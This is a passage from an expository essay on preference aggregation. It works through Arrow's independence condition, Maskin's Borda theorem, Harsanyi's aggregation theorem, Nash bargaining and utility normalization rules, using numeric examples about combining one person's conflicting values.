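Raw addition satisfies IIA. In the running example, A scores 10 and B scores 11 however the inputs score C. Raw addition is not ruled out by the theorem because it treats the units as meaningful, which raises the question of how meaningful a procedure needs the units to be. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers treat some of their axioms as filters on the ethically relevant information. An axiom filters out more information when it requires the same result under a larger class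 of rescalings.

Suppose that gains and losses are comparable between people but absolute levels are not. Then we may add a different constant to each person's utilities, but we may multiply them only by a positive number that is the same for everyone. In their 1970s work on the informational basis of collective choice, d'Aspremont and Gevers showed that if a procedure respects this kind of comparability and also satisfies unrestricted domain, IIA, anonymity and strong Pareto, it must rank options by the unweighted sum of utilities. Strong Pareto means that one option ranks above another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other, and that two options tie if everyone is indifferent between them.

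A small example shows how the proof works. Under these axioms, the ranking of two options depends only on their two lists of utilities, and by anonymity it doesn't matter who gets which number. Let x give two people utilities of 7 and 1, and let y give them 3 and 5, so that the utilities sum to 8 in both cases.

1. Write each list in increasing order: x is (1, 7) and y is (3, 5).
2. Subtract 1 from the first person's utilities and 5 from the second person's, which the axiom allows. Now x is (0, 2) and y is (2, 0).
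3. Sort again. Both lists are (0, 2), so x and y must tie.

The same steps reduce any two lists with equal sums to identical lists. If x's sum were higher, strong Pareto would put x ahead. Kevin Roberts extended the result in 1980, showing that even without requiring anonymity, and with only Arrow's weaker Pareto condition, there are fixed weights, none negative and not all zero, such that an option with a higher weighted sum always ranks higher.

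If instead levels are comparable but gains and losses are not, we can say who is worse off but not by how much. The result must then not change when we apply the same increasing function to everyone's utilities. Adding up utilities fails this test, because x and y have equal totals in the example, but squaring the utilities gives x a total of 50 and y a total of 34. Ranking options by the utility of their worst-off person passes, because an increasing function keeps y's minimum of 3 above x's minimum of 1.

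Roberts found that with comparable levels, IIA, anonymity and Pareto, a single *position* must decide. That position could be the worst-off, the median or even the best-off, so favoring the worst off requires a further axiom about equity. D'Aspremont and Gevers combined comparable levels with strong Pareto, IIA, anonymity and two more conditions. First, people who are indifferent among all the options don't affect the ranking. Second, when two people disagree and one of them is worse off under both options, the better-off person does not always prevail. Only leximin satisfies all of these conditions. It compares the worst-off people under each option, then the second worst-off if those tie, and so on.

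Both escapes depend on comparisons that someone has to justify. The weights in Armstrong's agenda are meant to supply comparable units. Comparable levels are harder to make sense of within one person. They require it to be meaningful to say that a person's ambition is worse off with the dull job than their attachment to family is with the job abroad, whereas saying that one person is worse off than another is at least familiar.

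Arrow imposed IIA partly to keep interpersonal comparisons out. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, reports Hildreth's early reply that any rule that settles disagreements without a dictator already compares people in some way. Hildreth's point implies that if such comparisons are forbidden, no rule is acceptable, and we don't need Arrow's theorem to prove it.

### Two demands inside Arrow's condition

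Peitler and Schlag separate two demands that Arrow's framework combines. They distinguish the *menu* (the options currently available) from the larger set of possible options. In their terms, IIA requires that the ranking of the menu not depend on anyone's preferences about options outside it. Menu independence requires that removing an option from the menu not change how the remaining options rank. Arrow assumed menu independence without listing it, because he supposed that one ranking of all possible options would guide the choice from every menu. Armstrong's picture proof, which deletes losing options, is also about menu independence.

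Menu independence and IIA together give the pairwise condition in the proof. Menu independence lets us rank a against b by shrinking the menu to those two options, and IIA then makes everyone's views of other options irrelevant.

The Borda rule can satisfy IIA or keep the same winner when a losing option is removed, but not both. Suppose that 45% of voters rank x first, z second and y last, and 55% rank y first, x second and z last. Per hundred voters, x gets 145 points, y gets 110 and z gets 45. Brandl and Brandt, following Sen, describe two ways to apply the rule if z then drops out. The *narrow* Borda rule recounts points using only the options on the menu, and y wins by 55 to 45. This satisfies IIA, but removing a losing option has changed the winner. The *broad* Borda rule keeps the old points, so x still wins, but this result depends on how voters rank z, which is no longer available.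 If the 45% had ranked z last instead of second, y would have won by 155 points to 145.

Range normalization has the same two versions. If we rescale U and V using only the menu, B beats A 1.1 to 1 while C is available, and the two tie at 1 once C is removed. If we rescale over all possible options, B stays ahead, but the utility V assigns to C affects the comparison even when nobody can choose C. Peitler and Schlag derive each version by weakening one of the two demands.

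Dropping menu independence does not avoid Arrow's impossibility if we keep the pairwise condition. Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) extends Arrow's theorem without assuming that choices from different menus are consistent with each other. The pivotal-voter proof doesn't need that assumption because it keeps the menu fixed.

### The case against IIA

Pearce gives an example with five kindergarten children. Four prefer x to y and the fifth prefers y to x, so x looks better. Then we learn that x gives each of the four 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, while the fifth child dies a terrifying death that y would prevent. The children's rankings haven't changed, but almost everyone judging the case would switch to y.

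As Pearce notes, IIA has nothing to exclude when there are only two options, so the original example is an argument against relying on rankings alone. Peitler and Schlag extend it to IIA by adding four options that are possible but not on the menu. In each, one of the first four children dies and every other child gets 1,001 toys. Suppose that every child gives death a utility of 0, 1,001 toys a utility of 1, and y a utility of 0.999. Relative utilitarianism over all six options ranks y above x, by 4.995 to 4. If we rescale using only x and y, each of the first four children's slight preference for x counts as much as the fifth child's life, and x wins by 4 to 1.

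The judgment of Solomon, which Piotr Dworczak suggested to Pearce, illustrates the same point using only rankings. Two women claim a baby, and Solomon introduces the option of cutting it in half. Each woman's first choice is to get the baby herself. If only one woman would rather let the other have the baby than see it cut in half, Solomon gives it to that woman. If their views about cutting were reversed, he would give it to the other woman. Under IIA, their views about an option he never carries out could not affect the decision.

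Pearce also argues more generally that satisfying IIA is evidence of irrationality. In the argument, a sympathetic observer must rank options for other people but sees only their rankings. The observer considers every way the options might feel to those people, keeps the possibilities that fit the rankings, and ranks the options by expected value. This observer can handle any profile, has transitive preferences, respects unanimity and treats people symmetrically, so by Arrow's theorem the observer must violate IIA. The argument adds no new mathematics, as Pearce acknowledges, and someone already committed to IIA could reject the observer instead. But it shows that a coherent person can want the information that IIA excludes.

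### The case for keeping IIA

Arrow defended IIA with the case of a candidate who dies after the voters have submitted their rankings. He argued that we should cross out the dead candidate's name and use what remains of the rankings. Pearce disagrees when the dead candidate was the winner, because the other candidates' positions relative to the winner may still be evidence of how much people like those candidates.

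A stronger defense concerns spoilers. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, uses an example inspired by the 2016 Republican primaries:

| 40% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Rubio | Kasich |
| Kasich | Kasich | Trump |
| Rubio | Trump | Rubio |

If the candidate with the most first-place votes wins, Trump wins with 40%, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to Trump. If the voters who rank Rubio first moved him to last, Kasich would win with 60%, even though no voter would have changed their preference between Trump and Kasich. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) rules out this kind of reversal.

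Without IIA, somebody also has to decide which unavailable options count as possible. In the running example, V's opinion of C can decide between A and B, so leaving C off the list of possibilities could change the choice. Peitler and Schlag raise this worry about an earlier approach by Sprumont, which takes the set of relevant outcomes as given. They argue that a planner who could choose that set freely could justify nearly any decision. Their own rule uses everything that is possible in a given setting, which limits the planner's freedom, but someone still has to decide what the setting includes. That would be hard for an AI that must evaluate all possible futures, and one extremely bad imaginable future could shrink an input's utility differences among all the realistic ones.

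### Menu independence and the last apple

In Sen's best-known case against menu independence, someone at a dinner table declines the last apple in the basket because taking it would be rude. If there were a second apple, the same person would take one. Their preference between taking an apple and taking nothing reverses when the menu changes, and this is not irrational. Peitler and Schlag suggest that fairness between people might similarly depend on what is feasible.

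One can defend menu independence by arguing that "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are different options and should be listed separately. This defense works only if we have an independent reason, such as politeness, to treat the two acts as different, because if every change of menu created new options, the condition would no longer exclude anything.

For a procedure that returns one utility function, a more direct reason to keep menu independence is that a single function ranks the remaining options the same way no matter which others disappear. If the ranking depended on the menu, the procedure would have to return a separate utility function for each menu, and an agent could change its preference between A and B just because somebody removed C. Armstrong wanted a utility function partly because the preferences it represents stay stable. Achieving that stability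 while keeping Arrow's other conditions requires giving up IIA.

### Maskin's weaker independence condition

Giving up IIA altogether would permit spoilers. Maskin therefore proposes a weaker version, modified IIA. The ranking of x and y must be the same in two profiles if every voter

- ranks x and y the same way in both, and
- ranks the same number of other options between them in both.

The number of options a voter ranks between x and y is a rough measure of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. Maskin proves that if an observer knows nothing in advance to distinguish the options, the expected difference between a voter's utilities for x and y is larger when z lies between them than when it doesn't. For instance, if three utilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, neighbors in the ranking are 1/4 apart on average, and the top and bottom options are 1/2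 apart.

Sen had doubts about this kind of inference. Many options can fall within a small interval, and a large interval may happen to contain none. Maskin's result concerns averages under an assumption of symmetry, so it doesn't answer this objection when we know something about how someone drew up the list of options.

Modified IIA still rules out the Rubio problem. The middle group never ranks Rubio between Kasich and Trump, so moving Rubio from first to last must not affect how those two compare. But the condition allows the Borda rule's reversal in the example with 45% and 55%, because z moves from between x and y to below both.

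Maskin then proves that the Borda rule is the only rule that satisfies modified IIA together with unrestricted domain, anonymity, neutrality, continuity, positive responsiveness and ranking consistency. Positive responsiveness means roughly that if some voters switch from preferring y to preferring x, then x can't fall relative to y, and a tie between them breaks in favor of x. Ranking consistency means that if several separate groups each produce the same strict ranking, the top option in that ranking also wins when the groups vote together. The theorem assumes strict rankings and treats the electorate as a continuum, so only the proportions of voters matter.

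The three-way cycle from the start of the section shows why the axioms lead to Borda scores. If a third of the voters have each of the three rankings, the symmetry of the profile forces a tie. Two thirds of the voters prefer x to y, with nothing in between, and one third prefer y to x, with z in between. Modified IIA therefore requires x and y to tie whenever the proportions are the same, regardless of how the two thirds are split between the rankings of voters 1 and 3. By positive responsiveness, x beats y if its share rises above two thirds and loses if it falls below. One preference that spans two places therefore cancels two that span one place, as in the Borda rule. Together, the axioms determine how to weigh different people's preferences against each other, although none of them explicitly compares the strength of those preferences.

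Every condition in the theorem is necessary. Runoff voting satisfies all of them except modified IIA, and a Borda rule that gives some voters extra weight satisfies all except anonymity. Maskin credits Gendler with a rule for three options that violates only ranking consistency. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) studies rules other than Borda that modified IIA permits.

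The Borda rule still fails ordinary IIA, but *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) measures how badly a rule fails it.

### Giving up transitivity

Brandl and Brandt keep IIA and a form of menu independence but drop transitivity. Their options include every mixture of some basic alternatives, such as a lottery or a division of money or time. They represent preferences by a function φ that assigns a number to each pair of options. φ(p, q) is positive if p is better than q, and φ(q, p) is its negative. For two mixtures, φ is the average of its values over all pairs of ingredients, one from each mixture. Ordinary utility functions are the special case φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q), but φ can also represent preferences that form a cycle.

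On this approach, Arrow's conditions no longer imply a dictator. With at least five basic alternatives and a sufficiently varied set of possible preferences, only one rule satisfies Pareto, IIA and anonymity. Brandl and Brandt call it pairwise utilitarianism. It adds everyone's φ with equal weight. For basic alternatives this is majority rule, which can produce cycles. But when all mixtures are available, there is always at least one that no other option beats. In the three-voter cycle, the unbeaten mixture combines x, y and z equally.

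In their main illustration, 100 delegates choose among four budgets:

| Delegates | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25 | A, B, C, D |
| 20 | B, A, C, D |
| 45 | C, A, D, B |
| 10 | D, B, C, A |

A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 10. The rule selects a mixture of one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C. Against A, the B part loses 20/3 votes on average and the C part gains 20/3, so the mixture ties with A. Similar calculations show that it ties with B and C, and it beats D. Withdrawing D would not change the choice.

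Ignoring irrelevant alternatives is a severe limitation for anyone who wants to combine strengths of preference. Brandl and Brandt prove that the inputs must take a special form, in which someone prefers one mixture to another if it is more likely to give the better outcome, no matter how much better. Even a person with the plain ranking a, b, c, d then has cyclic preferences about lotteries. Suppose the options are c for certain, a first lottery with a 40% chance of a and a 60% chance of d, and a second lottery with a 60% chance of b and a 40% chance of d. The person prefers c to the first lottery because c has a 60% chance of giving the better outcome. They prefer the first lottery to the second because it has a 40% chance of giving the better outcome and a 36% chance of giving the worse one. But they prefer the second lottery to c because it has a 60% chance of giving the better outcome.

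The usual objection to cyclic preferences is the money pump, in which someone pays a little for each swap around the cycle and ends up with their original option and less money. Brandl and Brandt answer that a person who could choose from all mixtures of the options would pick the best one and have no reason to trade. That seems right for a parliament dividing a single budget, but an agent that encounters its options one at a time may never get to choose from the full set.

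The result also cannot be turned back into a utility function. Brandl and Brandt show that if the combined preferences must meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, anonymity, Pareto and IIA are compatible only when every input has two levels, such as acceptable and unacceptable. In that case, with at least four alternatives, the only rule that satisfies all three axioms is approval voting, which counts the inputs in which each alternative is acceptable.

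## Why do rational procedures come out as weighted sums?

Raw addition, relative utilitarianism and the Borda rule all add something up. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave a reason why a procedure might have to. His aggregation theorem concerns inputs *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ and a result W that all meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. If W also respects Pareto for lotteries, and not only for plain options, then there are weights *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and a constant *b* such that

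W(*x*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*) + *b* for every option *x*.

Harsanyi reached this conclusion by requiring only that W rate two lotteries equally whenever every input does. This condition allows some weights to be zero or negative. Under strong Pareto, we can choose positive weights for all the inputs.

### A proof with four jobs

Suppose the running example has a fourth option D, a grand job an hour from the person's parents.

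| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| V | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |

An even gamble between A and B has an expected value of 5.5 under U and 5 under V, and so does an even gamble between C and D. Since the two gambles are equal under both U and V, Pareto requires them to be equal under W. Because W meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, its value for an even gamble is the average of its values for the two prizes, so W(A) + W(B) = W(C) + W(D). If W assigns 10, 11 and 3 to jobs A, B and C, it must assign 18 to D, as U + V does.

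Some combination *a*U + *b*V + *c* matches whatever values W gives A, B and C, because there are three equations and three unknowns. This combination obeys the same equation for D as U and V do, so it also matches W at D. Peitler and Schlag extend this to any finite number of options. Whenever one column of the table is a combination of the others, they use that relation to construct two lotteries to which every input assigns equal utility. Pareto then fixes the value of that column's option in the result.

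Strong Pareto makes the weights positive. A gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B has a value of 7.3 under U and 3 under V, while C has a value of 0 under U and 3 under V. The gamble is better than C under U and equal to it under V, so W must rank the gamble higher, which requires a positive weight on U. A similar comparison shows that the weight on V must also be positive.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a version that needs almost no algebra. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both dislike coconuts. In the first gamble, a coin flip decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In the second, the coin flip decides which person gets the fruit they like, while the other gets a coconut. Each person has a 50% chance of getting the fruit they like in either gamble, so by Pareto the gambles are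 equally good. If two coconuts count as 0, pleasing both people must be worth as much as pleasing Ann alone plus pleasing Bob alone. This argument assumes that every combination of individual outcomes is possible. Harsanyi's proof relied on the same assumption without stating it, but the proof with four jobs doesn't need it.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not determine the weights, and without Pareto's restriction on their signs it can fail to rule out any utility function. If A, B and C are the only outcomes, every utility function is a combination of U, V and a constant. Even (0, 0, 1), which puts C first, equals (100 − 10U − 9V)/73. Brandl notes that this normally happens when there are at least as many inputs as outcomes. Requiring positive weights rules out this example, but they can still be chosen as freely as U's unit was.

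The theorem also concerns one profile at a time. Giving weight 1 to (10, 1, 0) has the same effect as giving weight ½ to (20, 2, 0), so a weighted sum passes the units test if and only if the weights adjust to the units. To choose between adjustable and fixed weights, we need axioms that connect different profiles.

This matters when people cite the theorem to support a particular sum. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses it to motivate a reward function (the score a language model learns to maximize) that adds up users' utilities. The paper lists symmetric treatment of users among its conditions and concludes that the result is a plain sum. But symmetry gives equal weights only after someone has put the utilities on a common scale. The paper also acknowledges that its utilities describe fixed outcomes, whereas the theorem needs lotteries.

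A procedure that violates Pareto only slightly is still close to a weighted sum. Suppose W gives D a value of 20 instead of 18. The gamble between C and D is then worth 11.5 and the one between A and B only 10.5, although the two gambles have equal value under both inputs. The nearest weighted sum gives the four jobs 10.5, 11.5, 2.5 and 19.5, which differs from W by ½ on each job. Nascimento (2025) proves the general bound in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*. If W never values a unanimously favored lottery at more than ε below its rival, then some weighted sum stays within ε/2 of W.

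### Fair chances and equal outcomes

The premises are more controversial than the proof. Continuity excludes values that are infinitely more important than others, as *utilitarianism with and without expected utility* notes. Someone who wouldn't give up any closeness to family for any amount of career success could rank options by V and use U only to break ties. That ranking satisfies Pareto and independence, but it is not a weighted sum.

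The best-known objection concerns independence. Suppose Ann and Bob both need a medicine and there is only one dose. If giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob, then independence implies that flipping a coin is as good as giving it to Ann outright. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that the coin flip is better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

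One answer is to describe the outcomes more fully. *Social welfare functions and fairness* (Karni 1996) includes the fairness of the procedure in the definition of a social state, and shows that a sum of Harsanyi's kind then escapes the criticism. For instance, if the dose is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and a fair procedure is worth 0.1 to each person, the coin flip totals 1.2 and the outright gift totals 1. This seems like the right answer when people care about the procedure. But it carries the same danger as relisting Sen's last apple, since independence rules out nothing if every change of procedure creates a new outcome. It also doesn't help someone who thinks fair chances matter even if nobody involved wants them.

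I find the objection much weaker when the inputs are one person's values, because there is no one like Bob to complain that he never had a chance. A person may want a life with room for both family and ambition, but that is a preference about outcomes.

People who care about equal outcomes have a reason to reject Pareto for lotteries instead. In the fruit example, the gamble that pleases both people or neither always leaves them equally well off, while the alternative always leaves one better off than the other. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will prefer the first gamble, even though Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the two. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves counts this among the principled grounds for rejecting Pareto for lotteries.

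### Is a sum of utilities utilitarian?

Harsanyi thought his theorem justified utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem is about von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which may not measure well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this by supposing that everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people have five units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has ten units and the other none, the sum is about 3.2. Total well-being is the same in both cases, but the sum of utilities is higher in the equal one, so maximizing that sum is not utilitarian.

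Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory provided one. She compares the term to "size" in the claim that one box is twice the size of another, which could refer to the length of its sides, the area of its faces or its volume. On her account, Harsanyi didn't confuse utility with another quantity that was already defined, and the objection is "a semantic storm in a teacup". John Broome and Mathias Risse defend Harsanyi by appealing to measurement theory. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) accepts that they identified a feature of expected utility theory that the objection had ignored, but does not accept that this makes the normative case for utilitarianism.

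Even if Sen and Weymark are right, the theorem links attitudes to inequality with attitudes to risk. With square-root utilities, a guaranteed amount of well-being is better for a person than an even chance of double that amount or nothing. Anyone who accepts the premises and gives extra weight to the worse off must be just as cautious about risks to a single person's well-being.

A procedure for combining one person's values doesn't need a theory of well-being, but it has a similar problem. Armstrong's weights record how strongly someone feels about a comparison. These strengths may not match the utilities we would infer from the person's choices between gambles, and Harsanyi's theorem supports adding only those utilities.

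### Multiplying instead of adding

Someone persuaded by Diamond can keep Pareto and give up independence for the result. The usual alternative comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. Let *d*ᵢ be what input *i* gets if there is no agreement. Among the lotteries that leave no input below this fallback, the Nash product selects the one that maximizes

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ).

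The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, applies to two inputs. It finds the most that each could gain without pushing the other below the fallback, then picks the efficient lottery that gives both the same fraction of their maximum gain. Here is how these rules compare with relative utilitarianism if A, B and C are available and the fallback is worth 0 to both inputs:

| Rule | Chance of A | Chance of B | Expected U | Expected V |
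|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarianism | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Nash product | 4/9 | 5/9 | 5 | 5.56 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 9/19 | 10/19 | 5.26 | 5.26 |

Peitler and Schlag suggest picturing the two gains as the sides of a rectangle. The Nash product maximizes the rectangle's area, and relative utilitarianism maximizes its perimeter once both gains are on a 0-to-1 scale. On that scale, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes the rectangle a square.

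Doubling U doubles every product, so the Nash lottery stays the same. Adding a constant to U also changes nothing, provided that the fallback's utility rises by the same amount. But the result depends on which fallback is chosen. If it is C, which is worth 3 to V, the chance of A falls from 44% to about 29%. Multiplying utilities therefore requires zero points instead of the comparable units that adding requires. In a wage dispute, the fallback may be a strike. It is much less clear what the fallback is when ambition conflicts with attachment to family.

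The fallback also lets the Nash product avoid the contradiction in Armstrong's picture proof. If the fallback is worth 0 to both inputs, option 3 wins with a product of 2 × 2 = 4, and it still wins after options 4 and 5 are removed. Armstrong's rescaling makes the three remaining options symmetric, but it moves the fallback to (0, −2), so the whole problem is not symmetric and option 2 need not win.

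Peitler and Schlag prove that neither bargaining rule is compatible with a ranking that meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Suppose two options give the inputs utilities of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the fallback gives (0, 0). Both rules choose a coin flip between the options, worth (½, ½), over either option alone, but a ranking that meets the conditions can't place a coin flip above both of its possible outcomes.

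This also makes an agent's choices unstable. In the running example, the Nash lottery has a product of about 28. After the draw, the product is 0 if it picked job A or 10 if it picked job B, so an agent that recalculated would want to draw again. It can stop only if it remembers the chance that the losing input had.

The AI-safety researcher Scott Garrabrant defends a weighted version of the Nash product, in which the agent maximizes the weighted average of the logarithms of the inputs' expected utilities. Doubling an input adds the same amount to its logarithm for every option, so the choice stays the same. This rule maximizes a weighted geometric mean of the inputs, whereas Harsanyi's maximizes an arithmetic one. Garrabrant recommends it as a default when there is no principled way to compare people's utilities. He also shows that its choice maximizes a sum of suitably rescaled utilities.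 In the example, dividing U by 5 and V by 5.56, their values at the Nash lottery, makes A worth (2, 0) and B worth (0.2, 1.8). Both total 2, as does every lottery between them, so the Nash lottery ties for the highest sum. It is the only one that gives both inputs 1, so it also maximizes the smaller of the two. The weights in this sum depend on the menu, however, so a new option can change them.

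### Which compromises do people choose?

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether the sum or the Nash product better fits people's judgments. They asked US adults to imagine a health department considering three proposals that affect three equally large groups. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, longer lives or cheaper visits. In one pair of proposals, the first saves one group $1 and the other two $101 each, and the second saves every group $51. The first has the higher sum, 203 to 153, but the second has the higher product, 132,651 to 10,201.

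Participants chose the "best compromise", with or without charts. In one chart, area represented the sum, and in the other, volume represented the product. Each of the four conditions had 102 participants, who gave 216 responses to cases where the rules disagreed:

| | Area chart | Volume chart | Both charts | No chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the Nash product's proposal | 165 (76%) | 145 (67%) | 158 (73%) | 116 (54%) |
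| Chose the sum's proposal | 26 (12%) | 38 (18%) | 24 (11%) | 37 (17%) |

The product did much better than the sum, even when the chart illustrated the sum. It also did better than both sums with a penalty for inequality and a rule that maximizes the smallest benefit. The results without charts are harder to interpret, because when the product and the sum favored the same proposal, only 42% of the responses without charts were for it, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

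The experiment supports the Nash product less than the table suggests. Maximizing a product is the same as maximizing a sum of logarithms, as Moore and colleagues note. Someone who thinks each extra dollar or year is worth less than the last could add up utilities and still choose the proposal with the higher product. The study gave participants amounts of money and time, not von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so it can't distinguish these explanations. It also didn't include lotteries, where the two approaches differ most clearly. And the product depends on counting benefits from zero. If every group saved another $100 and we counted that too, the unequal proposal would have the higher product.

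The rules rarely disagree in the existing datasets that Moore and colleagues examined. The rules disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases (1.5%) in a collection of everyday moral dilemmas, and in 89 of 12,600 cases (0.7%) in a dataset about self-driving cars. They disagreed in 17% of the scenarios that Moore and colleagues generated randomly.

### When inputs disagree about probabilities

Harsanyi's theorem applies only when the probabilities are objective or everyone agrees on them. In 1995, Philippe Mongin studied the case where each input maximizes expected utility using its own probabilities and utilities, and the result must also maximize expected utility, using a single set of probabilities. According to Brandl's summary, the result can then satisfy Pareto only by copying one input's preferences, unless all the inputs have the same probabilities or the same utility function.

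People can agree for incompatible reasons. For example, two gentlemen may both favor a duel because each expects to win. Brandl gives an example with two states of the world and three outcomes, a, b and c. Act f leads to a in state 1 and b in state 2, while act g leads to c in either state.

| | Chance of state 1 | Utility of a, b, c | Expected utility of f | Expected utility of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
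| Agent 1 | 90% | 1, 0, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 2 | 10% | 0, 1, 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Agent 1 is indifferent and Agent 2 prefers f, so strong Pareto favors f. But if both agents believed the states were equally likely, f would be worth 0.5 to each of them, and both would prefer g. They would also both prefer g under any other shared belief that gave state 1 a probability between 20% and 90%.

In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed applying the Pareto condition only to acts whose outcomes have the same probabilities under every input's beliefs. Disagreements about facts then can't produce a spurious consensus. Under this condition, the combined utilities must be a weighted sum of the inputs' utilities, and the combined probabilities must be a weighted combination of the inputs' probabilities.

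Brandl strengthens this restricted condition into an axiom for cases where a completely indifferent agent acquires preferences. If society was indifferent between two acts, and the agent's new beliefs about the acts' possible outcomes match society's, then society must adopt the agent's preference between them. Together with anonymity, continuity and three other conditions, the axiom leads to a single rule, except at profiles where all utility functions are identical or exactly opposed. The rule averages the agents' probabilities and adds their range-normalized utilities. In the example, the states are equally likely under the averaged probabilities, so f scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and g scores 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. The rule therefore selects g. This violates the full Pareto condition, but the violation seems right in this case.

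Even the restricted condition can give the wrong answer when people have different information. In another of Brandl's examples, two agents consider bets on a race between three equally matched horses. One bet pays if horse 1 or horse 2 wins, and the other pays if horse 3 wins. The first agent privately learns that horse 1 can't run, and the second learns that horse 2 can't. Each now gives both bets a 50% chance, so the restricted condition requires indifference, even though horse 3 is certain to win. Averaging the agents' probabilities leaves horse 3 at 50%, but a geometric mean makes it certain to win, because any horse that either agent rules out gets zero. The agents could also solve the problem by talking to each other.

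Mongin's result is less of a problem when the inputs are all one person's values, because that person normally has a single set of beliefs. For a group, a designer could take only the utilities from people and estimate the probabilities separately. Greaves cites an argument for this by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who say that people have authority over their own tastes but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. With one set of probabilities for everybody, Harsanyi's theorem applies again, although the procedure may then override a choice that everyone involved would have made.

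## Which axioms fix the weights?

Harsanyi's theorem accepts any positive weights, so someone still has to decide how much one unit of U counts next to one unit of V. The usual approach is to choose a measure of how spread out an input's utilities are and divide each input by its own spread. For an input *u*, let *q*(*x*) be the share of importance given to option *x*, which is the same for every option unless there is a reason to vary it, and let μ = Σ *q*(*x*)*u*(*x*) be the mean. The main proposals divide *u* by these quantities:

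- Range normalization: max *u* − min *u*.
- Max-mean normalization: max *u* − μ.
- Mean-min normalization: μ − min *u*.
- Mean-difference normalization: Σ Σ *q*(*x*)*q*(*y*)|*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)|, the average gap between two options drawn at random.
- Variance normalization: σ, the standard deviation, where σ² = Σ *q*(*x*)(*u*(*x*) − μ)².

An input that is indifferent among all the options has zero spread and can't be divided by it, but leaving that input out doesn't change the ranking. Relative utilitarianism divides each input by its range and then adds the results without further weighting.

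Ted Lockhart proposed range normalization for moral theories in 2000. The mean-min rule goes back to Sen, who mentioned it in 1970 to show that other rules could be defended as symmetric just as well as the range rule. Andrew Sepielli later used the max-mean rule to make the same point.

In the running example, where U = (10, 1, 0) and V = (0, 10, 3), B wins under range normalization. Now let D be a bad job on another continent, worth 0 to U and −10 to V. (It replaces the job near the parents that was called D before.) Nobody would choose it, since B is better for both ambition and family. Here are the totals for A and B, with each input's worst option at 0:

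| Normalization | A | B | A, with D added | B, with D added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Max-mean | 1.58 | 1.92 | 2.46 | 2.30 |
| Mean-min | 2.73 | 2.58 | 4.57 | 2.22 |
| Mean-difference | 2.25 | 2.48 | 3.85 | 2.80 |
| Variance | 2.22 | 2.61 | 3.77 | 3.02 |

Adding D doubles V's range, which halves V's weight under range normalization and makes A the winner. D has the same effect under max-mean, mean-difference and variance normalization, although people usually raise this problem against range normalization. Under mean-min, A was already ahead before D was added.

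In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong interprets most of these units as prices. The scenario is that a nemesis, who wants *u* to be as low as possible, is about to make all the decisions. The range is the most utility that an agent with utility function *u* would pay to take over from the nemesis. Max-mean is what the agent would pay to take over from somebody who chooses at random, and mean-min is what it would pay to replace the nemesis with the random chooser. The mean difference is the average price of exchanging the worse of two random options for the better. Variance doesn't fit this interpretation because it depends on squared utilities. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, max-mean is also what an agent that didn't know its own utility function would pay to learn it, since it could only act at random until then.

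### Weakening Arrow's independence condition

Of the methods on the list, range normalization has the most axiomatic work behind it. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, showed that relative utilitarianism is the only solution that satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. The main change is to IIA, which is weakened so that the result can respond to strength of preference.

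The weakened form of IIA concerns *redundant* options. An option is redundant if a single lottery over the other options is exactly as good as it for every input. In the running example, an option worth 5.5 to U and 5 to V would be redundant, because an even gamble between A and B has those same values. If every option outside a menu is redundant, the ranking of the menu must depend only on the inputs' preferences over the menu. Dhillon and Mertens combine this condition with anonymity, continuity and a weak monotonicity condition (roughly, that an input's support for an option must not count against that option).

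Börgers and Choo (2017) explain in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* that the continuity condition has to be intricate, because Graciela Chichilnisky proved that no anonymous rule that respects unanimity is continuous in the simple sense. Even under relative utilitarianism, the combined preferences can jump. Suppose one input's utilities for three options are (1, 0.5 + ε, 0) and another's are (0, 0.5 − 0.5ε, 1). The sum is (1, 1 + 0.5ε, 1). For any positive ε, however small, this represents the same preferences as (1, 2, 1), but at ε = 0 all three options tie.

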